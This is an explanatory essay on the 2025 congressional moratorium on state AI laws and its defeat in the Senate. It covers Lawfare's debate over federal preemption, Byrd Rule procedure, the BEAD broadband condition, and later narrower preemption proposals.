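# Lawfare's debate over the federal moratorium on state AI laws

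## What the moratorium said and how the Senate struck it out

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published arguments about it while Congress was deciding and has followed the question since. The day after the Senate vote, Lawfare launched Scaling Laws, a podcast on AI law and policy produced with the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) introduced the show, which they host, in *Lawfare Presents*. Kevin Frazier is a senior editor at Lawfare and a fellow at the Texas law school, and Alan Rozenshtein is Lawfare's research director and teaches law at the University of Minnesota.

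Frazier had also taken a side in the dispute. On May 9, days before a House committee published its draft of the moratorium, Lawfare ran an article in which he and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute urged Congress to override state AI laws.

### Preemption and moratoriums

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails where the two conflict. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. Courts infer field preemption when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate. Even where Congress has not legislated, the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that judges drew from the Constitution, bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce.

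Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a Q&A for R Street, classed the moratorium as express preemption because its wording forbids enforcement outright. According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a critical report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, preemption ordinarily replaces state statutes with federal ones, while a moratorium pauses state authority without requiring a federal standard in exchange. If a federal standard replaced state law, for example, a company selling hiring software would follow a federal rule on AI in hiring instead of Colorado's. Under a moratorium, neither rule would apply, though older federal laws against discrimination still would.

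Congress has done something similar before, and the two sides cite the same statutes for opposite purposes. Frazier and Thierer point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked certain state taxes on internet access and online commerce without replacing them with a federal tax, and to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Gabriel Weil (2025), a law professor at Touro University, names both as the nearest precedents in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, a Lawfare article of May 30, but finds them far narrower than the moratorium, since they concerned taxes and airline "rates, routes, or services." He considered it unprecedented to preempt state law on the moratorium's scale without any substantial federal policy alongside it.

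### The text and its exceptions

Under section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, for ten years from enactment, no state or political subdivision, such as a city or county, "may enforce" any law or regulation of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." An AI model is a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from defined inputs. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that operates even partly by AI. An automated decision system is any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making." This last definition would cover a credit score from an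 old-fashioned statistical formula.

The ban applied only to enforcement, so a state legislature could still have passed an AI law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed this out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, but she doubted that states would pass laws they could not enforce.

A "rule of construction" then sets out what states may go on enforcing:

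- **Paragraph (A)(i)** covers laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, to facilitate its deployment, or to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that people adopt it more easily.
- **Paragraph (A)(ii)** covers laws that impose no substantive requirement on AI, whether on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax. It allows such a requirement in two cases: where federal law imposes it, or where a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems with comparable functions. (A generally applicable law is one that treats AI like other technology and does not single it out.)
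- **Paragraph (A)(iii)** covers laws that impose no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.
- **Paragraph (B)** covers any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty.

*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that House Republicans added paragraph (B) and the reference to interstate commerce shortly before the bill passed 215 to 214.

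Three state laws show how the ban and its exceptions apply. Colorado's AI Act, then due to take effect in February 2026, requires developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The ban covers the act because it regulates AI systems by name. No exception applies, because the act's purpose is not to ease deployment, its duties come from state law and fall only on AI, and it relies on civil enforcement.

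The moratorium could have blocked or spared a law on election deepfakes, depending on the penalty. Montana lets a candidate sue over a deceptive AI-edited video that someone distributes within 60 days of an election without a disclosure, and lets the state's elections regulator impose civil penalties. Cantwell listed this law among those the moratorium would block. If Montana had also made the conduct a crime, prosecutors could have kept enforcing the criminal provision, but candidates would still have lost the right to sue.

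The third case is an ordinary consumer protection statute. Suppose a company falsely advertises that doctors review its chatbot's medical advice, and a state attorney general sues under a law against deceptive practices. The statute applies to every seller alike, so it meets the condition in paragraph (A)(ii). It does not meet paragraph (A)(i), because its purpose is not to help AI spread. Whether the statute survives depends on whether meeting one part of paragraph (A) is enough.

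Weil disagreed with Frazier and Thierer, writing for R Street, about this kind of law. Some supporters of the moratorium said it exempted generally applicable laws, but Weil answered that neither the House-passed text nor the earlier committee version appeared to support them. Frazier and Thierer listed the exceptions as alternatives, so that a law needed to meet only one, and concluded that general consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws would remain in force. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan had read the committee draft much the same way in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis for the IAPP.

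Weil's reading fits the wording better, though the Lawfare article does not go through the grammar. The word "and" joins the three parts of paragraph (A), and "or" appears only before paragraph (B). Read literally, the exception protects a general law only if that law's main purpose is also to promote AI, and almost no general law has that purpose. Frazier and Thierer had another way to reach their result, however. The bill never defined "regulating," and courts often apply a presumption against preemption, under which they do not read a federal statute to override states' traditional powers unless Congress made that purpose clear. A judge might hold that a deceptive-practices law does not regulate AI and so needs no exception. That outcome is plausible, but it depends on the judge, and companies would have had every reason to litigate the point.

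The moratorium would probably have blocked only parts of state privacy laws. Cantwell counted 17 states that let consumers opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's finances, health or behavior. Both Cantwell and Zweifel-Keegan expected the moratorium to block such provisions and leave the rest of each statute in force.

Clearer grammar would not have settled everything, either. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written for the Institute for Law & AI some months after the vote, Charlie Bullock (2025) found very little agreement among experts on what “generally applicable” covers. Bullock's hard case is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against imitation of their voices. The act forbids imitation by any technological means, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI.

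### Weil's Byrd Rule argument

The House put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation bills can pass the Senate by simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, and provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can object to such a provision on the floor. The presiding officer rules on the objection with the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, and keeping an offending provision takes 60 votes. In practice, the parliamentarian hears both parties beforehand, and the majority drops whatever she advises against.

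A provision that has no budget effect of its own can stay despite these tests if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does. This exception explains why section 43201 first gives the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI and only then addresses state AI laws. Zweifel-Keegan inferred that the theory was that a patchwork of differing state laws, all of which a company must satisfy at the same time, would slow the spread of commercial AI and so hamper the department's purchases.

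Weil thought it implausible to call a ten-year ban on state regulation a necessary condition of one department's software upgrade. Without that link, the provision had to qualify on the basis of its own budget effects, and Weil could find only remote ones, such as a change in what agencies pay for AI products. Frazier and Thierer set out supporters' broader argument that a uniform national market might grow faster and yield more tax revenue.

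Two rulings from 2021 made that argument hard to sustain. The parliamentarian advised that a higher federal minimum wage did not belong in a reconciliation bill. The Congressional Budget Office had projected that it would substantially affect the budget, but she considered those effects incidental to a broad change in labor policy. She gave similar advice on a proposal to give some undocumented immigrants legal status, which she called a "tremendous and enduring policy change." Weil argued that both measures affected the federal budget far more directly than the moratorium did. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, a Republican who wanted a single national rule, was also unsure the ban could get through Senate procedure, Fortune (2025) reported in mid-May.

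Weil then considered how Republicans might still pass the provision. They could hope that no senator objected, pressure or replace the parliamentarian, or have the presiding officer disregard her advice. Weil thought each unlikely to work, and noted that Majority Leader John Thune had called overruling the parliamentarian "totally akin to killing the filibuster."

### The link to broadband money

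Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, changed the text instead. The Senate version of June 5 made the moratorium a condition of money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). The bill would add $500 million to this $42.45 billion fund for broadband in the states. Because the money now went to the states, a promise by them could more plausibly count as a term of the grant. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), from the law firm Covington, attributes the change to an expectation that the House's blanket ban would fail.

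The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared this version over the weekend of June 21, which Inside Global Tech called a surprise. Within days she reopened her review. According to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025), the issue was whether the condition applied to the new $500 million, as Cruz maintained, or to the whole $42 billion. Cruz issued a revision that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), relabeled the scheme "voluntary" and a "temporary pause." On June 27 Senate Democrats announced that MacDonough had found the provision compliant "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million," as quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

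Weil's forecast was therefore only partly right. No one reported a ruling on the House text, which Weil had analyzed, but the fact that the Senate rewrote it suggests that its drafters shared Weil's view. Weil had not foreseen that the parliamentarian would accept a different link to spending, so the Byrd Rule changed the moratorium's form but did not keep it off the Senate floor.

The dispute over amounts continued after the ruling. The Commerce Department had already obligated, or legally committed, all the BEAD money to states, but states still needed approval before they could spend it. Neenan (2025), in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, explained that the department could take back a state's money if the state accepted any of the new funds and then violated the moratorium. Cruz's office replied that no state had to accept them. Cantwell feared that the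 Commerce Secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new funds. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the governor of Texas, Cruz's home state, had just signed an AI law that would probably put the money at risk.

Mackenzie Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, found a further flaw. The Senate text said that no recipient "may enforce" AI laws and did not make loss of funds the only sanction. Courts had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private companies sue to block state laws, notably in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). An AI company could likewise have sued a state, or raised the moratorium as a defense when a state sued it. They argued that a right for outsiders to sue is not a condition of a grant, unlike a state's promise to the Commerce Department. If they were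 right, a state that took the money would have faced something close to the House's ban, without even the exception for criminal penalties, which the Center for American Progress noted was missing from the Senate version.

### The compromise and the vote

By late June, four Republican votes would be enough to strip out the provision if every Democrat voted to do so, according to Axios. The Texas Tribune listed Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among the provision's most ardent opponents, and winning over any one of the four might have saved it.

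Cruz negotiated with Blackburn, whose state is home to much of the music industry. Their June 29 amendment cut the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing several kinds of law, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

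That qualification may have undone the concession. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, observed that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is very likely disproportionate. They rejected the reading that the qualification applies only to the last item in the list, the common law, partly because a comma sets the phrase apart from everything before it. On their analysis, the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably have lost protection. Supporters disagreed. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* describes the amendment as simply adding specific examples to an existing exemption. However, the article acknowledges that critics were still debating what the closing words meant, so Blackburn had little of the certainty she had bargained for.

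Opposition grew quickly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a Democratic release, quotes a coalition of more than 130 organizations that believed the new language endangered child safety laws. Blackburn then abandoned the deal. Until Congress passed federal protections for children and privacy online, Blackburn said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." Blackburn joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, during a marathon of votes on the budget bill, as the Transparency Coalition's *Senate strikes AI regulation ban from budget bill* (2025) reported.

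The vote count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Once Blackburn had gone back to opposing the provision, it had probably already lost, so its supporters gained little by voting for it. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also cautioned that the result did not show near-unanimous opposition to overriding state AI laws. It attributed the result to the way the drafters had contorted the proposal to fit reconciliation.

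Scaling Laws devoted its first episode to the defeat the next day. In *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), the hosts spoke with Thierer and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lawfare's summary attributes the outcome to procedural hurdles, confusing legislative language and political maneuvering. The first two causes were closely connected, since the BEAD condition, which created much of the confusion, resulted from the need to satisfy the Byrd Rule. The episode also covered Republican divisions over technology policy, and whether Congress's failure to act was a sign of breakdown or a deliberate choice. Its reading list shows that most of the participants (Frazier, Thierer and Rozenshtein) had each co-written a Lawfare article in favor of preempting state AI laws. At the end of the year, the introduction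 to another episode on Lawfare attributed the moratorium's end to "a quick vibe shift." That may describe the senators who changed sides in the last hours, but Hawley, Paul and Johnson had opposed the moratorium before the compromise was offered.

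## The case for overriding state AI laws

The case for preemption first appeared in Lawfare a year before the moratorium, in response to a single state bill. In June 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It covered models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to "provide reasonable assurance," under oath, that such a model could not cause $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure in the state, or a mass-casualty event involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued that Congress should take such decisions away from the states.

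Dean Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He and Rozenshtein have since gone to work for AI developers. Rozenshtein's Lawfare author page, *Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, on leave from the University of Minnesota. Ball became Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI in July 2026, and announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He added that he would publish the newsletter without advance approval from anyone at the company. The 2024 article predates both jobs, though it lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the critics of SB 1047.

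### Keeping states out of model regulation

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that a state was equipped to regulate AI. California would have needed experts able to oversee some of the most complex technology ever built, and it would have had to hire them on government pay scales while facing a $60 billion budget deficit. Its legislators also had no access to classified intelligence, which could help them judge how dangerous a model is and what the country would lose by slowing its AI companies.

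Ball and Rozenshtein also feared a patchwork of state laws, because companies need to distribute frontier models over the internet to as many customers as possible to recoup their investment. The country had not yet decided whether to regulate the models themselves or only their harmful uses, and they wanted that decided once, nationally. They opposed waiting to see whether state rules became onerous, since AI companies commit their money years ahead and an early mistake could be hard to undo.

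Ball and Rozenshtein thought the most fundamental objection was democratic. Most of the leading labs are in California, so its legislature could set the acceptable level of risk for all Americans, most of whom cannot vote there. They argued that a state was the wrong body to weigh the danger of a catastrophe, without saying that people who feared one were wrong. They suggested that Congress might have chosen not to regulate models. A bipartisan Senate group had just recommended $32 billion for AI research and the enforcement of existing laws, and gave model regulation a low priority.

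The argument from capacity is much weaker if Congress does nothing, because federal expertise protects no one until a federal body uses it. The democratic argument still holds, as long as Congress's inaction is a choice. That is hard to show, and Ball and Rozenshtein claimed only that it "may be" one.

Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to preempt model-level regulation and, as far as possible, nothing else. Model-level regulation governs how a model is built and released, for example through licenses or mandatory safety standards. They distinguished it from use-level regulation, which sets rules for AI in particular settings, such as classrooms, police departments or insurance companies, and from conduct-level regulation, which relies on technology-neutral laws, such as those against fraud, that apply whatever tool the offender used. They wrote that states could reasonably differ over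 AI in hiring or customer service, but they compared rules for models to standards for electrical outlets, which don't vary by state.

They offered three ways to write such a law:

- Congress could bar state laws that hinder the distribution of open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and alter. Developers would stop releasing such models if they had to answer for what strangers did with them. If a state law would restrict open models, Congress could stop the state from applying it to closed ones as well.
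- Congress could reserve technical standards to federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A state could still set standards for the AI that its own agencies buy.
- Congress could limit state liability law to a rebuttable presumption that the user is responsible for misuse. Engineers can tell a failed brake from a distracted driver, but Ball and Rozenshtein thought that no one yet understood AI models well enough to divide blame in that way.

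Ball and Rozenshtein's plan was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The House text would have blocked Colorado's AI Act, which they had classed as a regulation of use, a field they mostly left to the states. They acknowledged that the levels of regulation overlap and that even a targeted statute would override some rules on use and conduct. Liability is the clearest example, since many lawyers would call a developer's duty to pay for harm ordinary tort law, while Ball and Rozenshtein usually counted it as model-level regulation. Like the moratorium, their plan did not require Congress to replace the state laws it displaced with a federal rule.

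### From model rules to a general pause

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts introduced similar bills. In their May 9 Lawfare article, *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted a thousand AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day, the vast majority of them in the states.

Frazier and Thierer approved of some state measures, such as bills to study how governments use AI and a Montana law protecting the public's access to computing resources. They objected to model-level safety bills like New York's RAISE Act, which would have required a third party to inspect AI labs every year, and to bills against algorithmic discrimination, including the one Colorado had already passed. The second objection went well beyond Ball and Rozenshtein's position because it covered laws on how employers, lenders and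 others use AI. Frazier and Thierer argued that such laws treat new products as guilty until proven innocent, and that vague terms like "reasonable care" and "high-risk" would multiply the uncertainty from state to state.

Frazier and Thierer's own account weakens their claim that the discrimination bills create a patchwork. The leading bills came out of a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states who were trying to write a uniform law. If all those states had passed identical copies of Colorado's act, companies would have faced one standard, but Frazier and Thierer would still have opposed it because they objected mainly to what the bills required.

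Frazier and Thierer's article treated preemption as urgent because of competition with China. It quoted Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as saying that America would fall behind if it regulated like Europe or California. The claim is plausible for a law that delays training, but the article does not estimate how much any state law would slow a lab. Not all supporters of preemption still describe AI as a race. Dean Ball of OpenAI said in September 2026 that "we should not think about AI as a race," according to Berruezo (2026).

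Frazier and Thierer also relied on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. The framers wanted Congress to take the lead on such questions, they wrote, "even if that meant delaying substantive action." The clause strongly supports Congress's power to preempt state AI laws, but it does not show that Congress should do so or by itself stop states from legislating in the meantime.

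Frazier and Thierer saw two options for Congress. It could expressly preempt state rules and set a uniform national standard, with few exceptions beyond matters such as local policing and education. If that proved too difficult, it could adopt a "learning period moratorium," a temporary pause on new AI regulations while experts studied what was needed. R Street had proposed the idea a year earlier. Frazier and Thierer said federal rules, such as minimum transparency standards, could come later, and called these details "secondary" to removing the states' power. The House text went further than this pause because it also stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed.

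Of the two Scaling Laws hosts, Rozenshtein argued for preempting a much smaller class of laws than Frazier did. Frazier remains at the University of Texas and at Lawfare. He is also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made him an adjunct research fellow in February 2026. As of November 2026, the latest episodes listed by Scaling Laws had Frazier as host, without Rozenshtein.

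### How heavy the patchwork was

Most bills fail, so the figure of a thousand bills overstates the burden of state AI laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills that became law in 2025, 136 of them in states that Donald Trump won in 2024. It made the count in September, before Newsom had finished signing that year's bills. The law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) gives 150 for the year, citing a Stanford University report. The two counts presumably use different definitions of an AI law. By either count, no more than about a fifth of the bills passed.

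Many of the other bills would have bothered no one. The federation quotes Ball as saying that only a few dozen of the thousand bills amounted to substantive regulation. Ball also conceded in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that the vast majority were harmless, such as those that set up study committees. In *AI Federalism*, published in Lawfare on November 24, 2025, Bullock judged that the state laws then in effect did not significantly burden companies that develop or deploy AI. Colorado's act, which critics cited most, had not taken effect, and the state's legislature had voted to delay it.

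In *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (2025), Kristin O'Donoghue, then a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. O'Donoghue did find real costs. Colorado and Utah require different disclosures, for example, so a company needs a separate compliance process for each. The lack of a clear conflict is a fair answer to anyone who claims that state laws make national business impossible, but Frazier and Thierer had mostly argued that the costs would add up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same prediction to a Senate committee that week, saying it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules.

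O'Donoghue agreed with Frazier and Thierer that the costs fall hardest on small firms. So did Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would deter competition even as he signed his state's act, and he asked Congress for a national approach. But this argument supports preempting some laws more than others. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and New York's proposals covered only the largest frontier models. Startups have more to fear from laws on how AI is used, such as Colorado's, and Ball and Rozenshtein would have left such laws largely alone. Model-level rules would hurt startups mainly if they discouraged larger companies from releasing the open-weight models that startups build on.

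By 2026 there was stronger evidence of inconsistency. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports that lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills that session. It attributes the problem to inconsistency between states rather than to any single rule. It also found that broad frameworks like Colorado's had lost ground to narrower rules on particular products and uses. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that 21 states had not yet enacted an AI law that year, and that fewer states seemed on track to do so than before. Among states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, 61 percent of Republican states and 69 percent of Democratic ones had enacted such laws, so Guthrie's contrast between America and California describes the politics poorly.

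The patchwork of state laws was thus still mostly a prediction when Frazier and Thierer wrote. A prediction can justify acting early, and Bullock, who opposed the moratorium, accepted that a premature rule can lock an industry into a bad path. But the thousand bills did not prove that Congress needed to stop nearly all of them.

### The precedents

The statutes that Frazier and Thierer cited as precedents differ in which powers they took from the states and in what federal policy accompanied them.

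| Statute | What states lost | Accompanying federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Act of 1976 | Their own equivalents of copyright | A full federal copyright law |
| Telecommunications Act of 1996 | Rules that prohibit a company from offering telecommunications service, or have that effect | A detailed federal regime under the Federal Communications Commission |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 | "Multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce, and taxes on internet access | No replacement tax; the ban ran for three years at first and became permanent in 2016 |
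| Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 | Nothing that Frazier and Thierer identify | A pause on federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight, which expires in 2028 |

Unlike the others, the spaceflight law held back federal regulators, by Frazier and Thierer's own description. It supports the idea of a learning period for a young industry, but it isn't a precedent for overriding the states.

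The telecommunications law looks more promising, and Frazier and Thierer suggested that Congress borrow its wording. It targets state rules that keep companies out of a market, and the same section lets states keep protecting consumers and public safety if they treat competitors alike. Similar wording for AI would stop a state from banning chatbots but would probably still let it require a chatbot's maker to disclose that users are talking to a machine.

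This leaves the Internet Tax Freedom Act as the nearest match, but O'Donoghue shared Weil's objection that it was far narrower than the moratorium.

Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, testimony to a House subcommittee that September, added broader examples. Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and it calls for railroad safety rules to be "nationally uniform to the extent practicable." Both statutes come with extensive federal regulation, and the railroad statute lets states regulate a subject until the federal government does. Bullock concluded that Congress has preempted broadly only where it also regulated heavily. The precedents therefore give decent support to a narrow ban, or to a broad one with federal rules attached, but the moratorium was broad and had no such rules.

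### Narrower proposals after the Senate vote

After the Senate removed the moratorium, its supporters in Lawfare asked for less. Frazier (2025) testified on September 18, at the same hearing as Thierer. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, he argued that the federal government should govern the development of frontier models and each state should govern the use of AI within its borders, which brought him close to Ball and Rozenshtein's 2024 position.

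Frazier's main reason was that one state's rules on AI training inevitably affect other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers must raise pigs whose meat is sold there, although the law affected farmers across the country. Frazier argued that farmers could raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, whereas a lab cannot afford 50 training runs. He told the subcommittee that "a pig is a pig," but that a model trained under one state's rules will differ from one trained under another's.

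The distinction is a strong argument against a law that dictates how a lab trains its models. It is a weaker argument against a law that makes the lab publish its safety plans, such as California's SB 53, which Newsom signed later that month, because publishing them need not change the model that Americans in other states use. Companies can also adjust much of a chatbot's behavior after training, with instructions and filters that could vary by location.

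Five days after the hearing, Lawfare published *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025), which contains a draft statute called the UNITE-AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws on "AI innovation," which it defines as designing, training or distributing AI systems for general availability. States would keep their laws on "AI use," such as limits on AI in policing or disclosure rules for deepfakes in political advertisements. In doubtful cases, courts would consider whether a law requires changes to a model's design or training. Under that test, Colorado could probably enforce the duties its AI act places on employers and other deployers, but the duties it places on developers would be at risk. In May, Frazier and Thierer had presented the Colorado act as an example of what Congress should stop.

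A state could also ask NIST for a waiver to enforce a law on AI innovation, as long as the law expired within 18 months and the state studied its effects. Frazier wanted state experiments to produce data and have an end date, because laws without an expiry date tend to stay on the books. The waiver would probably help few states. The draft preempts these laws because their effects spread across the country, yet it grants waivers only to laws with minimal effects elsewhere. The draft also contains no substantive federal safety rules and gives NIST no power to write any. It would have left the same gap as the moratorium, but in a narrower field and for three years instead of ten.

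In his testimony, Thierer similarly distinguished between AI development and use but reserved more for the federal government. He would have preempted state requirements for audits and impact assessments meant to prevent discrimination, leaving states to punish harm afterward under general laws. Colorado requires such assessments from businesses that use AI, so Thierer's plan would probably have blocked a requirement that Frazier's would have allowed.

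Ball's *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional in the autumn of 2025, proposed trading permanent federal transparency rules for three years of preemption. Ball had been a White House adviser for part of that year and helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan. In August he became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted the trade as legislation. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework stating which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and when it would halt training or release. A developer would also have to publish a "model spec," a document describing how its AI is supposed to behave, if it had 25 million monthly users in the United States and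 minors might foreseeably use its product, or if its language model was meant primarily for children. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both requirements.

In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure, and mental health. The ban would cover only rules on how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI, and general laws would continue to apply.

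In 2024 Ball and Rozenshtein had wanted to restrict state liability regimes, but Ball's new proposal relied on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, to compensate people harmed by AI. He described this as a change of heart. The four areas also seem to leave out much of what had worried him about SB 1047. Read literally, the draft would not stop a state from licensing frontier models to prevent biological attacks, because such a law does not concern pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

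Ball accepted Bullock's point that preemption works best where people already agree on the right rules, and he conceded that no such agreement existed for AI. But he replied that the technology was too new for statutes of this kind, and that many state laws would distract developers even if the laws never conflicted. This claim is more cautious than the patchwork argument of May 2025 and harder to test.

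Bullock thought the proposal struck "approximately the correct balance," though he found the mental health category much too broad and suggested two years of preemption might be better than three. The bargain has since gained sponsors in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that pairs three years of preemption with mandatory transparency and third-party audits.

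## The case for leaving states free to regulate

Ten days after Lawfare ran Frazier and Thierer's article, it published the opposing case. In *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, Hester and Marcus (2025) urged Congress to leave the states free to act. Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University.

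They adapted the article from an open letter that seven other state legislators signed: Senators James Maroney of Connecticut, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and Kristen Gonzalez of New York, Representatives Kristin Bahner and Steve Elkins of Minnesota and Monique Priestley of Vermont, and Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. All seven are Democrats, but Swift and Whitford (2025), in *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement*, reported in late June that Republican lawmakers from six states had condemned the Senate's version, partly on constitutional grounds.

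### A ban with nothing in return

Hester and Marcus began by contrasting the states' record with that of Congress. In 2024 alone, 31 states enacted AI legislation or resolutions, and at least 27 passed laws on deepfakes. They wrote that Congress had "done almost nothing" and now proposed to stop the states without offering any federal protection in exchange.

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, the original letter by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, includes a direct answer to Frazier and Thierer that the Lawfare version leaves out. Frazier and Thierer contrasted a single national standard with a patchwork of state laws. The signers called this a false choice because they thought Congress was unlikely to pass a strong AI law, so the real alternative to state laws was almost no law at all. This argument works well against the moratorium and against Frazier and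 Thierer's fallback, a "learning period" without federal rules, but less well against their first option, a national standard. It also overlooks older federal laws against discrimination.

The signers also doubted that state laws would affect competition with China. Developers in both countries use the same techniques and similar data, they argued, so neither country would gain a lasting lead. They criticized Frazier and Thierer for not estimating the costs of regulation, but called those costs modest without giving an estimate themselves. They also called the costs trivial for trillion-dollar companies, which leaves out the small firms that O'Donoghue and Polis worried about.

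Hester and Marcus cited a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. The poll suggests that voters wanted regulation, but not that they wanted it from the states.

Their final political argument was that technology companies had worked on the provision "behind closed doors" to escape state rules. As evidence, they quoted a Politico report that OpenAI, Meta, Google, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were urging Washington to pass national rules that would rein in state laws. The report is evidence that industry lobbied for preemption, but it does not establish who wrote the moratorium, and companies that ask for national rules are not necessarily asking to go unregulated.

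### How much state law the ban would have reached

Hester and Marcus overstated the moratorium's scope in places. They wrote that it would stop states from regulating AI "in any way," although even the committee draft had exceptions. They also predicted that it would block 20 states' election deepfake laws. The later exemption for criminal penalties would have spared some of those laws.

Their least defensible claim was that the ban would undo "literally every bit of state privacy legislation." A state law that lets customers see or delete the personal data a shop holds usually does not regulate AI or automated decisions. The ban was more likely to undo narrower provisions, such as the right to opt out of profiling. A developer required under a deletion right to remove someone's data from a training set could also have argued that the state was regulating an AI model.

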